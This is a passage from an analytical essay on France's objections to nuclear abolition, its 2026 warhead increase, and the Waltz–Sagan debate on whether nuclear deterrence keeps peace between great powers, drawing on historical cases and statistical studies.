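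The demand that others match France is easier to sympathise with. The ministry noted that France stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium in 1996, and remarked, fairly, that not every nuclear power had done as much. But in *France's Nuclear Stance*, Journé argued that France stopped testing once its weapons scientists could continue by simulation, and closed the plants once it had enough material for the foreseeable future. By her account, it retired its short-range missiles, which had alarmed the Germans because they would have landed on German soil, when their use had become inconceivable. She did give France credit for giving up its test site, which it cannot rebuild. If she is right, France was asking others to give up things they might still want, when it had mostly given up what it no longer needed.

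The word "reciprocity" is also odd here, because it normally means that each side moves because the other does. French leaders say that the size of their arsenal does not depend on anyone else's, because they keep it at "strict sufficiency", the lowest level compatible with the strategic context. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament*, Tertrais doubted that France would feel compelled to cut even if the United States and Russia went down to 2,000 weapons each, and he saw no reason for Sarkozy's plan by itself to lead to further French cuts if it were carried out. He thought France might join proportional reductions among all the nuclear powers if Washington seriously backed them, but mainly because staying out would be politically awkward. France was therefore asking others to follow its example without promising anything more if they did.

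The ministry closed by saying that France could continue disarming only if the will to progress was "unanimously shared", a phrase Jacques Chirac had used as president in 2006. Read literally, this condition lets any one nuclear state delay disarmament by all the others.

French officials also worried that talk of abolition would distract governments from Iran and North Korea. This objection is less explicit in the two official texts, though the ministry listed responding to proliferation crises as its first priority. Gérard Errera, then the ministry's secretary general, came closest to making it in public when he opened Global Zero's own conference in Paris in December 2008. He told the audience not to be naive, because eliminating more weapons would not persuade countries that break their commitments to start keeping them. Tertrais reports the fear of distraction as a French view, and shares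 it. The worry about diplomats' time is reasonable, but the sanctions that Obama obtained against Iran suggest that a government can promote abolition and respond to proliferation at the same time.

Despite these objections, France signed a text about a world without nuclear weapons. In July 2009, at L'Aquila in Italy, the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial powers that then included Russia, committed themselves to "creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons". They renewed the commitment at Deauville in France in May 2011, adding that disarmament should promote stability and leave nobody's security diminished. According to *France and Nuclear Abolition* (Tertrais 2009), Paris saw the L'Aquila sentence as a milestone in reconciling the three Western nuclear powers. France could accept the sentence because the leaders had promised only to create conditions, and a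 government that thinks those conditions are decades away can make that promise without changing its plans.

### Suez and the contrast with Britain

French attitudes to the bomb go back to the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France, acting with Israel, attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Tertrais writes that the British decided they could best influence Washington by working more closely with it, while the French drew the opposite lesson, that only a fully independent deterrent could secure their freedom of action.

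France had secretly begun work on a bomb before the Suez crisis, without a firm decision by any head of government. Journé dates the real political decision, which was also secret, to November 1956, when the atomic energy commission and the defence ministry agreed on a programme of studies, prototypes and tests. France exploded its first device in February 1960. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and could expect its missiles to reach American cities, and Charles de Gaulle did not believe that an American president would risk those cities to defend Europe. He took French forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966.

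This history makes nuclear zero less appealing to France than to Britain. France built its bomb to avoid depending on others, but in a world without nuclear weapons it would depend on inspectors, on other governments keeping their word, and on conventional forces, the strongest of which are American.

Britain, which buys its Trident missiles from the United States, found it easier to endorse the goal. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, did so in June 2007, and Young, who compared the two countries for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found Labour and Conservative politicians largely agreed on it two years later. The public mood differed too. In a French defence ministry poll of 2006, 61 percent thought France needed nuclear weapons to defend itself. In a *Guardian* poll of July 2009, 54 percent of British respondents preferred abandoning nuclear weapons to paying for a new generation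 of Trident. (The questions were different, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.)

But Britain and France were both renewing their missile submarines, and both insisted that disarmament must be gradual and include the other nuclear powers. Tertrais called the difference between Paris and its allies a "rhetorical gap" rather than a real gap in doctrine. That seems mostly right for 2009, though Britain did go further in a few practical ways, such as working with Norway on how to verify that a state has dismantled a warhead. Unlike France, it also did not ask for complete conventional disarmament alongside nuclear disarmament.

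Sarkozy said in Cherbourg that the deterrent was "neither a matter of prestige nor a question of rank" but the nation's life insurance policy. Tertrais agrees that status no longer matters, though he says it did in the 1950s and 1960s, and he points out that France had its permanent seat on the Security Council long before it had a bomb. But Journé found other French statements that describe the weapon as an essential element of the country's international standing. If she is right that status is still part of the motive, a safer world will not be enough to persuade France to give up its nuclear weapons.

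Tertrais tried to work out what would be enough for France to give up its nuclear weapons. His scenarios are his own, not government policy. To join an American-led move to zero, France would want every nuclear-capable state to take part, a verified end to proliferation, working treaties on conventional, chemical and biological arms, a democratic evolution in Russia and a stable Middle East. It might also want a missile shield over Europe. In another scenario, France disarms alone after Russia becomes a full democracy anchored in the West. He thought this would be easier if the United States kept its own weapons as a last line of defence for Europe, so American disarmament could make French disarmament harder.

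In his last scenario, America, Russia and China all move to zero together. Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden would then press France to follow, and he thought a country that wanted to stay a leading power in Europe would find that pressure hard to resist. France would delay and wait for proof that the big arsenals were really shrinking, but it would probably go along. This suggests that France's long list of security conditions is less fixed than it appears.

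### Seeking zero while keeping an arsenal

Obama promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons and to keep an effective arsenal until then. In *France and Nuclear Abolition*, Tertrais saw an "inherent contradiction" between moving effectively towards abolition and keeping a deterrent that is credible technically, operationally and politically.

Tertrais started from the fact that a deterrent needs constant upkeep. For as long as a state has nuclear weapons, it must keep recruiting people to inspect ageing warheads, replace parts, train crews and guard storage sites. Once young physicists hear that the government means to abolish the arsenal, they have a reason to choose other careers, and legislators have a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The arsenal then deteriorates while it still exists, and accidents become more likely. As a warning, Tertrais cited the nuclear-armed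 missiles that the US Air Force lost track of in 2007 and the missile components that the United States had mistakenly sent to Taiwan.

Tertrais also pointed out that a country with thousands of warheads can aim at an enemy's forces, while one with very few may have to threaten cities to deter anyone. The four statesmen had presented abolition as in keeping with America's moral heritage, and he asked whether threatening whole populations again on the way to abolition would be consistent with that heritage. The objection is serious, but it applies to any very small arsenal, including one a government means to keep permanently.

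The four statesmen answered the worry about upkeep, without naming Tertrais, in "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" (*Wall Street Journal*, 20 January 2010). Shultz and colleagues repeated that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but wrote that until then American weapons had to be safe from accidental explosion, secure against unauthorised use, and reliable enough to continue to deter. They asked for more money for the three national weapons laboratories, whose budgets for the relevant science and engineering had fallen sharply over the previous five years.

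The four relied on a study by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government and had seen the classified data. JASON found that the laboratories could extend the life of existing warheads by decades using the methods they already had. It also warned that the necessary expertise was under threat, partly from a "perceived lack of mission importance". The four thought that adequate and stable funding would deal with this. They argued that confidence in each weapon matters more as the number falls, and that the laboratories' scientists would still be needed to detect cheating once no weapons were left. They borrowed Perry's phrase "two parallel paths", one that maintains deterrence and another that reduces the danger through arms control and non-proliferation.

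The JASON warning is close to what Tertrais feared. But most of the budget cuts and both of the mishaps he cited came before the Prague speech, so a president's commitment to zero cannot have caused them. They look more like results of neglect after the Cold War. The United States has since approved a very large modernisation programme, so the declared goal did not lead to the decay he expected. If anything, disarmament was more at risk than the arsenal, because spending on laboratories and submarines brings contracts and jobs, while disarmament had no comparable support to sustain it once relations with Russia and China soured.

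Tertrais's argument is stronger for the later stages. He wrote that the hardest steps would be those that really committed Washington to abolition, such as ending investment in the weapons complex and in new forces. At some point a government has to stop training weapons designers or admit that it is not going to zero, and the 2010 article does not explain how to get past that point while other countries still have bombs. The contradiction is real, but a state would face it near the end of the process and could make deep cuts first.

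### The American version of "conditions first"

France was not alone in wanting political change first. In 2009 a commission set up by the US Congress reported on US strategic posture. Perry, one of the four statesmen, led it with James Schlesinger, who had been secretary of defense under Nixon and Ford. In the passage Tertrais quotes, the commission found that the conditions that might make abolition possible did not exist, and that creating them would require "a fundamental transformation of the world political order".

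Speaking for himself, Schlesinger was blunter, and attributed the American drive for abolition to "a combination of American utopianism and American parochialism". Tertrais agreed. He did not explain the parochialism, but another part of his article suggests what it might be. Some abolitionists argued that modern conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones. Tertrais replied that this may be true for the United States, but that none of its allies or adversaries has the same conventional forces. He thought Russia and China would refuse to give up the weapons that offset American strength.

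Perry could put his name to both the commission's report and the abolitionist articles without contradicting himself, because the four statesmen had always said that zero was a long way off. In their 2011 article on deterrence, they moved closer to the French view, conceding that some states would keep relying on nuclear weapons until their regional conflicts were dealt with. They wrote that a world without nuclear weapons would not simply be "today's world minus nuclear weapons". Both camps therefore accepted that politics had to change, but they disagreed about whether governments could use disarmament, and the promise of it, to bring that change about.

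In 2008 the statesmen called a clear statement of the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons the only way to build the trust that cooperation would require. Tertrais partly agreed, writing that arms control and politics are a "two-way street". But he distinguished arms control, which may only cap or regulate weapons, from disarmament, which gets rid of them. American and Soviet leaders began to disarm only in the late 1980s, after the political atmosphere had changed. He thought it was backwards to expect abolition to free America, Russia and China to work together.

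His example is less one-sided than he suggests. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and by December 1987 he and Reagan had signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Relations had improved by then, but the Berlin Wall was still standing, and the two sides had not settled the future of Germany or Eastern Europe. They were able to start destroying weapons before they resolved the Cold War, and the inspections that followed gave each side some evidence that the other was keeping its word. But both kept thousands of other warheads, so the treaty is weak evidence of whether a state would give up its last hundred.

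Events since then favour Tertrais. Decades of treaties did not stop relations between Washington and Moscow from collapsing, and most of the treaties collapsed too. Agreements can probably help a relationship that is already improving, but there is much less evidence that they can rescue one that is getting worse.

Those who put security conditions before disarmament need to explain how the conditions will be met. Tertrais's list of what a transition to zero would involve includes settling Kashmir, Palestine, Taiwan, Korea and the security of Europe. Sixteen years later, governments have settled none of them. Making abolition wait for all of them is close to opposing it outright. Tertrais nevertheless wrote that abolition was "not an unreachable goal" and could imagine it even before July 2045, a century after the first nuclear test, if great-power relations improved durably. Such an improvement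 would probably require political change inside Russia and China.

Tertrais also conceded, as many opponents of abolition would not, that if zero became politically feasible, it would "almost automatically" become technically feasible. He argued that inspection would be far more manageable among states on such good terms, and that after several decades without a working bomb the know-how and materials might begin to disappear. This removes a good part of the usual case against abolition, which treats verification as a separate obstacle. But the argument is a little too convenient, because inspectors are most needed between states that have reason to be suspicious of each other. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, when neither government would have called the other a friend. Relations could also worsen again after the weapons were gone, and Tertrais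 does not explain what would keep the political conditions in place.

### Dissent at home and the larger arsenal

In a *Le Monde* article on 14 October 2009, two former French prime ministers, the conservative Alain Juppé and the Socialist Michel Rocard, broke with the official line. They wrote it with Alain Richard, a former Socialist defence minister, and Bernard Norlain, a retired air force general. According to Young's summary, they argued that nuclear deterrence was losing its relevance and that disarmament would strengthen the effort against proliferation. They called on France to state firmly that it would take part.

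Hardly anyone responded. In Britain, three of the four former ministers who had written a similar article in 2008 went on to join a cross-party parliamentary group for disarmament, but Young found no sign of a similar group in Paris. Rocard had argued for abolition the year before, and Journé reports that one critic professed himself bewildered by "so much thoughtlessness". She notes that every French party except the Greens accepted the deterrent, but attributes this consensus largely to a lack of information, since parliament seldom debated the subject and the government disclosed little. This is some reason to doubt that the consensus reflected careful consideration. Juppé's office may also have mattered more than his opinion, since he was foreign minister when the Foreign Ministry sent Bousquet its guarded reply in July 2011.

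France has since moved further from zero. At the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads. He did not give the size of the increase, and said that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. It is the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). His reasons were rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the risks of proliferation and the chance of adversaries acting together. He called the rules of arms control "a field of ruins", saying that the Americans and Russians had let their treaties end, Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the test ban, and China would not join any agreement.

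Macron still described a world without nuclear weapons as France's "horizon", a description Sarkozy had not used in 2008, when France was cutting its arsenal. Macron also predicted that the next half-century would be an age of nuclear weapons.

The increase supports the French argument in one respect. Sarkozy had said that France responds to changes in its security, and it has now done so in both directions, halving its arsenal after the Cold War and enlarging it after Russia invaded Ukraine. The condition was evidently not just an excuse for leaving its arsenal unchanged. But the increase also shows how little the principle rules out. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a defence ministry brochure issued after the speech, maintains that France still keeps its forces at the lowest level compatible with the strategic environment, and that neither the extra warheads nor the secrecy changes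 this. The government alone decides what that level is, and because it no longer publishes the total, outsiders can no longer see whether "strict sufficiency" means 300 warheads or 500.

The disarmament campaigner Jean-Marie Collin, quoted in L'Humanité (2026), accused Macron of helping to destroy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Collin remains in a minority. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, found that Macron's speech was well received by European partners and preserved a relative consensus at home, despite strong criticism beforehand. In October Macron watched a submarine fire an unarmed missile off Brittany and called the test a "strong and clear" message to France's adversaries (Blick, *Macron assiste à un tir de missile nucléaire*, 2026).

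The speech may make French disarmament harder in another way. Under what Macron calls "forward deterrence", allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, and France may at times station parts of its strategic air force on their territory. Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark have agreed to work with France on the idea, alongside Britain. Macron offers them no formal guarantee and will not share the decision to fire, so he is asking them to trust a protector in much the way de Gaulle refused to. Macron argues that the arrangement will make Europeans feel safer and less inclined to build their own bombs. If he is right, a later French president who wanted to eliminate the country's arsenal would have to reassure these allies as well as the French.

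## Do nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers?

The French government wanted the world to become safer before France disarmed. Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had already made it safer, at least for the major powers, and that abolishing them would bring back the danger of world war. If he was right, abolition would be a bad goal even if every government disarmed without cheating.

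### Waltz's theory

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, started from anarchy, the term theorists of international politics use for the absence of any authority above states to protect them. Each state therefore has to provide for its own security. He thought war becomes less likely when states can do that without conquering anyone, and when the losses from a war rise relative to what the winner could gain.

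In his view, armies and fleets deter poorly because the damage they threaten is "distant, limited, and problematic". Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1854 and went carelessly into the Crimean War. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although they thought their forces evenly matched. Japan's plan in 1941 depended on Germany defeating the Soviet Union and on the Americans losing the will to fight within a year or two. Because none of these governments could be sure how the war would go, each could hope to succeed.

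Nuclear weapons reverse the effect of uncertainty. A leader who thinks of invading a nuclear state may lose no cities, but he cannot rule out losing ten, and his army can do little to prevent it. He can see that a province isn't worth that risk without closely estimating the balance of forces. So in Waltz's theory, an attacker is deterred if he is certain that retaliation could come and that he could not bear it, even if he is not certain that it will come.

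A small arsenal is therefore enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive one. To disarm a country with ten warheads and ten dummies, an attacker would have to know how many were real, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. In 1979 a writer using the pseudonym Justin Galen estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough, and asked what the Soviet Union could gain that would be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk.

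Some statistical evidence supports this part of the theory. In *Survivability not superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed Kroenig's finding that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win nuclear crises. They found that this advantage was no longer statistically significant once they calculated the uncertainty correctly, and that having a survivable arsenal had a more consistent effect. They also warned that nuclear crises are too rare for firm conclusions.

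An old puzzle about deterrence is why anyone should believe a threat to retaliate. If Russia destroyed Chicago, the United States would gain nothing by destroying Moscow in return, and might lose New York. Waltz thought this was the wrong question, because the attacker would have to risk his country on the victim's restraint, and even a small chance of retaliation is enough to stop him. The defender also usually cares more about keeping its own territory than the attacker does about taking it. This is convincing for a Russian invasion of France, but less so for disputed land or distant interests. Waltz acknowledged this, and expected nuclear states to keep fighting where little was at stake.

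He concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared". Few strategists went that far, but the case against abolition depends only on the narrower claim that the existing great powers deter one another.

Waltz originally attributed the peace since 1945 to nuclear weapons and to bipolarity, the division of the world between only two great powers, which made it easier for each to see where danger lay. By 2010 the Soviet Union had been gone for almost two decades, the major powers were still at peace, and he credited the weapons alone. The lasting peace is fair evidence for the bomb over bipolarity. But Waltz had found his causes by asking what was new after 1945, and he left out other changes. American troops stayed in Europe and Japan, former enemies traded with each other, and people who had lived through two world wars did not want a third. The American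 political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that developed countries were giving up major war much as they had given up duelling, and would have done so without the bomb.

Both explanations fit the long peace. Waltz's better explains how leaders behaved in the worst crises, since Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly feared nuclear war in October 1962 and not just another world war. Mueller's better explains why many pairs of rich countries with no nuclear weapons of their own, such as Germany and Italy, never come near fighting.

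### Abolition and the weak

When Waltz debated Scott Sagan in The National Interest in 2010, he applied the theory to zero. Abolition, Waltz wrote, would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III". If fear of annihilation is what stops great powers from fighting, then without it their leaders could again hope to win at a bearable price. (He also expected governments to cheat on a ban and to rearm in a crisis.)

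Waltz thought weak states had the best reason to want the bomb, because the United States might invade them. By his count the Americans invaded six poor and weak countries in the twenty years from 1983, ending with Iraq. In January 2002 George W. Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil", and the next year he invaded Iraq. Iran and North Korea had to assume they might be next. Neither could build an army capable of stopping the American one, so only nuclear weapons could keep the Americans out. Waltz had argued in 1981 that a weak state's nuclear threat is especially believable, because it could lose everything within days of a conventional attack and has no allies to protect.

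Events since then fit his account quite well. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, before Iran had a weapon, but has not attacked North Korea, which has dozens. The comparison is imperfect, because North Korean artillery within range of Seoul discouraged an American attack long before the first North Korean test. Iran's case also shows a risk in taking Waltz's advice, since trying to build the bomb can provoke the attack that having it would deter. Waltz recognised the danger but thought preventive strikes rarely achieve much. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which he said made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons.

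Nuclear weapons protect weak states from invasion, but they also protect a state that has just invaded another. Waltz accepted this, writing in his later book with Sagan that if the Americans had thought in 1990 that Iraq had a few bombs, they would have had to respond differently to its seizure of Kuwait, perhaps with only an embargo. Peace between nuclear states can therefore mean leaving a conquest in place. Since 2022 the fear of nuclear war has helped keep NATO's troops out of Ukraine. Deterrence has succeeded there by Waltz's standard, though Ukrainians have benefited much less from it.

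### Sagan's replies

Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, had been arguing with Waltz in print since 1995. His main objection was that Waltz wrote as if each state were a single, sensible person. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg's 2002 review of their joint book in The National Interest, summarises that objection. Sagan argued that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" control the weapons. Military officers may press for a preventive war while a rival is still building its first bombs. Left to themselves, they may also build forces that an enemy could destroy in one blow, which tempts the enemy to try. Weapons can also go off by accident. UN inspectors found that the Iraqi bomb design of the early 1990s was so unstable that the bomb might have exploded if it fell off a desk.

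Waltz answered that every nuclear state had kept control of its weapons even when they were crude, because every state has strong reasons to. But the US Air Force had strong reasons too, and it still lost track of six warheads in 2007. Still, no mishap has yet caused a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate a completely unfair fight, since a single disaster would prove Sagan right, while Waltz needs deterrence to hold in every crisis. Abolitionists have the same disadvantage, because they need every former nuclear state to stay disarmed.

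In 2010 Sagan found it revealing that the word "terrorism" did not appear in Waltz's essay. Sagan's opening article listed terrorists' attempts to get a bomb. The Red Army Faction attacked an American base in West Germany in 1977, hoping to steal nuclear weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for recruits in the Russian military in the 1990s. Only after its nuclear efforts failed did it turn to sarin gas, which it released in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda recruited senior Pakistani nuclear scientists. *Waltz Responds* called terrorists "a big annoyance" who could not destroy a society or govern territory, and said everyone should be relieved to have weak enemies instead of strong ones. Waltz dismisses the threat too quickly, since a single stolen bomb could kill far more people than the attacks of September 2001. But Sagan's point is about the danger of keeping nuclear weapons, and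 it doesn't weaken Waltz's claim that they stop great powers from fighting.

Sagan also argued that nobody could choose to return to the Cold War's two cautious superpowers. The alternatives, he wrote, were a world without nuclear weapons and a world with many more nuclear states. Waltz questioned why those were the alternatives. Many more countries can build the bomb than do, and he thought most of them refrain because they feel secure without it, regardless of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far he has been right about the number of nuclear states, which was nine in 2010 and is nine now. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If most countries feel safe without nuclear weapons, something else must be keeping them safe. American protection can explain this for Japan and Germany, but hardly for Brazil or Indonesia.

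Sagan and Waltz disagreed most sharply about Hitler. Sagan called Waltz's view of war "apolitical" because it explained the outbreak of war in 1939 without mentioning the Nazis' ambition to master Europe. He said he would want an American arsenal if the United States faced such a leader, but that Russia and China posed no threat of that kind. That reply is less reassuring than it was in 2010, because Russia has since invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats. Waltz had argued in 1981 that Hitler's calculations were realistic until the invasion of Poland, so the prospect of sudden mass death in Germany would have stopped him. By 1945 Hitler no longer cared what happened to Germany, but Waltz thought Hitler's subordinates might have disobeyed him, as they apparently did when he ordered gas warfare. Waltz also thought no enemy would have pushed a nuclear Germany to total defeat, which means that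 the Allies would have had to leave the Nazis in power.

### Crises and the appeal to history

Trachtenberg thought that Sagan, despite criticising Waltz, had conceded too much to him. If the trouble with nuclear weapons is careless organisations, better locks and safer designs would fix it, and Waltz's peaceful nuclear world would follow. Trachtenberg thought the problem was political. Waltz assumed that one side starts a war and that fear of retaliation would deter that side. But on Trachtenberg's reading, neither Britain nor Germany wanted to fight the other in 1939. Each refused to give way over Poland and hoped the other would. It is hard to say which of them nuclear weapons would have deterred if both had had them.

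In a crisis between two nuclear states, each knows that the other is frightened and can try to exploit that. If Moscow believes Washington will back down rather than risk a nuclear exchange, it has a reason to stand firm over Berlin. Schelling called such crises contests in risk-taking, which the more determined or more reckless side tends to win. Trachtenberg pointed out that the Soviet Union became tougher after it broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. In 1962 the Americans accepted a showdown over Cuba that they knew could lead to general war. Trachtenberg thought they would probably have invaded at the end of October if there had been no settlement, even though they believed some of the missiles there would be ready to fire by then.

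This criticism is more serious than Sagan's because it applies to sane leaders with well-guarded weapons. Waltz could answer that the superpowers settled in 1962 and avoided another crisis as dangerous for years afterwards. But he also expected "a few judiciously delivered warheads" to sober everyone up if deterrence failed, and nothing supports that beyond his own intuition. Eisenhower, by contrast, privately told his officials that America would have to keep firing until it had "finished off the enemy".

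In *Icons Off the Mark*, Harald Müller (2013) accused both Waltz and Schelling of assuming that they could safely infer the future from the past, relying on a notion of strategic rationality that led them into contradictions, and framing the historical record in favour of deterrence. The first charge is fair. Waltz boasted that peace between nuclear states was the only proposition in his field to have "passed every test", but many years of peace do not show that it will last.

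The more interesting charge is that Waltz contradicts himself. He argues that leaders are extremely careful while they have nuclear weapons, but would stumble into a world war or a scramble for bombs once the weapons were gone. One might expect leaders who are prudent enough to make deterrence work to manage disarmament too. Waltz can probably answer this, since his leaders are equally calculating in both worlds and only the damage they expect from a war has changed. The third charge is harder to answer, because he counts every quiet year in favour of deterrence but gives no weight to the close calls, on the grounds that they ended well.

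### Have nuclear states fought each other?

Waltz's 2010 claim that since the Second World War "states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another" is false if taken literally. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea in the early 1950s, and there are three larger cases.

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River, and a bigger battle followed there on 15 March. At least several dozen people died, though the two sides never agreed on the number. That August they clashed again in Central Asia, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The crisis eased after the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September.

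The clashes are evidence both for and against Waltz's view. He expected weak nuclear states to be extremely cautious, yet Mao's soldiers attacked a country with a vastly larger arsenal. But the Soviet Union considered destroying China's small, primitive nuclear force and then held back, as Waltz would have predicted. Nobody can be sure that the Chinese bombs were the reason, because a land war with China was frightening in itself. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk, calls the history of close calls a necessary but incomplete guide to the future, since such episodes are few and historians often interpret them differently.

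The second case is the Kargil War of 1999, which Sagan used against Waltz. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, to occupy heights on the Indian side. India fought to drive them out. Sagan wrote that more than a thousand soldiers died, and that the war happened because Pakistani generals thought their new nuclear arsenal would let them take territory safely.

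Political scientists usually require a thousand battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* found that the mountain fighting between India and Pakistan may have killed as few as 352 soldiers on both sides combined. A theory of nuclear peace should not depend on whether 352 or 1,000 soldiers died, because in either case the two countries fought and both kept the fighting small.

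India's reasons for holding back are also disputed. Its troops never crossed the Line of Control, although crossing would have made the campaign easier. The army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said the government wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) compares the two accounts and concludes that the available evidence cannot decide between them. The paper casts similar doubt on claims that the bomb emboldened Pakistan, which weakens Sagan's example as well as Waltz's.

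The fighting of May 2025 went deeper into Pakistan. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including some in the populous province of Punjab. Pakistan retaliated, and over four days the two air forces fought and each side struck the other's bases with missiles and drones. A ceasefire came on 10 May. Several dozen people died, by the two governments' counts. The conflict seems to count against Waltz's 2010 claim that the tests of 1998 had ensured "a prolonged peace" between the two countries.

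He also expected nuclear weapons to spare Pakistan a ruinous conventional arms race with India. But in 2025 the two sides fought with modern jets bought from China and France, so they evidently still thought conventional forces worth paying for. They may have been right. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* uses a mathematical model of conventional wars that can escalate into nuclear ones, and finds that because of this risk a state may need larger conventional forces to deter an attack.

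Waltz's narrower claim holds in all three cases. No two nuclear states have fought a major war, and in each episode they stopped well short of one. His 2010 essay also claimed that nuclear states "do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries", which is false. America's invasion of Iraq, which he complained about earlier in the same essay, is a counterexample.

### What the statistics can tell

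Political scientists have tried to measure nuclear weapons' effect on war by recording which pairs of states fought each year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) estimated that a pair of states was about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war when both had nuclear weapons, but more likely to when only one did.

In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, Bell and Miller (2013) repeated the analysis and traced the huge number to a computational error. In a fuller article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more suitable and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to small clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state did have more small clashes. They attributed this to states taking on wider interests once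 they have the bomb, rather than using it as a shield, which counts against Sagan's reading of Kargil.

"Not significantly less likely" leaves open the possibility that nuclear weapons have an effect. Bailo and Goldsmith counted 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, against 13,813 pairs in which neither state was nuclear. Most of the non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had nothing to fight about, so they make a poor comparison for India and Pakistan. Many of the nuclear pairs are no more useful, since deterrence isn't needed to explain the peace between Britain and France. The countries that build bombs tend to be the ones with enemies, and this alone makes nuclear states look prone to conflict. Suh (2023), in *Does the bomb really embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with more attention to such differences and found that the emboldening effect was fragile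 but the deterrent effect remained.

There is little evidence to work with, and its strength depends heavily on whether the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan counts as a war. Only four of the nuclear pairs were serious rivals of the kind Waltz had in mind: the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and China, the Soviet Union and China, and India and Pakistan. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, their rivalries add up to 172 years. Suppose that without nuclear weapons each pair would have had a 1-in-50 chance of war every year. By this rough calculation, the chance of no war in 172 such years is about 3 percent, so a record of no wars would be decent evidence that something was preventing war. If Kargil counts as a war, the relevant figure is the chance of at most one war, which is about 14 percent, and the evidence is weaker.

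Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to see whether the long peace might just be luck. He found that large wars arrive so irregularly that a quiet stretch like the one after 1945 is not unusual enough to rule out chance. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a change in the pattern. This doesn't show that the peace was luck, and because his data include wars between states without nuclear weapons, such as the Iran-Iraq War, his result bears only indirectly on Waltz's argument. Still, the dates alone don't prove that deterrence has kept the peace since 1945.

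Other studies look at how nuclear states behave short of war. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, although nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. Some strategists have long suspected that nuclear states fight each other more at lower levels because they feel safe from all-out war, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith tested it on three pairs of rivals, combining data from other pairs to estimate how much conflict each would have had without nuclear weapons. The results fitted the paradox for only one of the three.

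But nuclear states can fight each other through proxies, as the superpowers did in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added such indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. If this is right, nuclear weapons have moved some of the killing from the great powers to poorer countries.

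### A break-even sum

Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons prevent great-power war, they may not be worth keeping, because a nuclear war could kill far more people than the wars they prevent. He acknowledged in 1981 that one might prefer a world with more frequent but less destructive wars. He thought that choice had disappeared when the United States built the bomb, but the abolitionists want to make it available again.

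If a great-power war without nuclear weapons would kill 60 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and had a 1-in-50 chance of breaking out each year, the expected toll would be 1.2 million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but a nuclear war would kill 600 million, the weapons save lives on average only while the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 1.2 million divided by 600 million, or 1 in 500. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, the threshold is about 1 in 4,200. If nuclear weapons prevent only half of the great-power wars, each threshold is halved.

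| Deaths in a nuclear war | Break-even yearly chance if the weapons prevent all great-power wars | If they prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 billion | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 8,300 |

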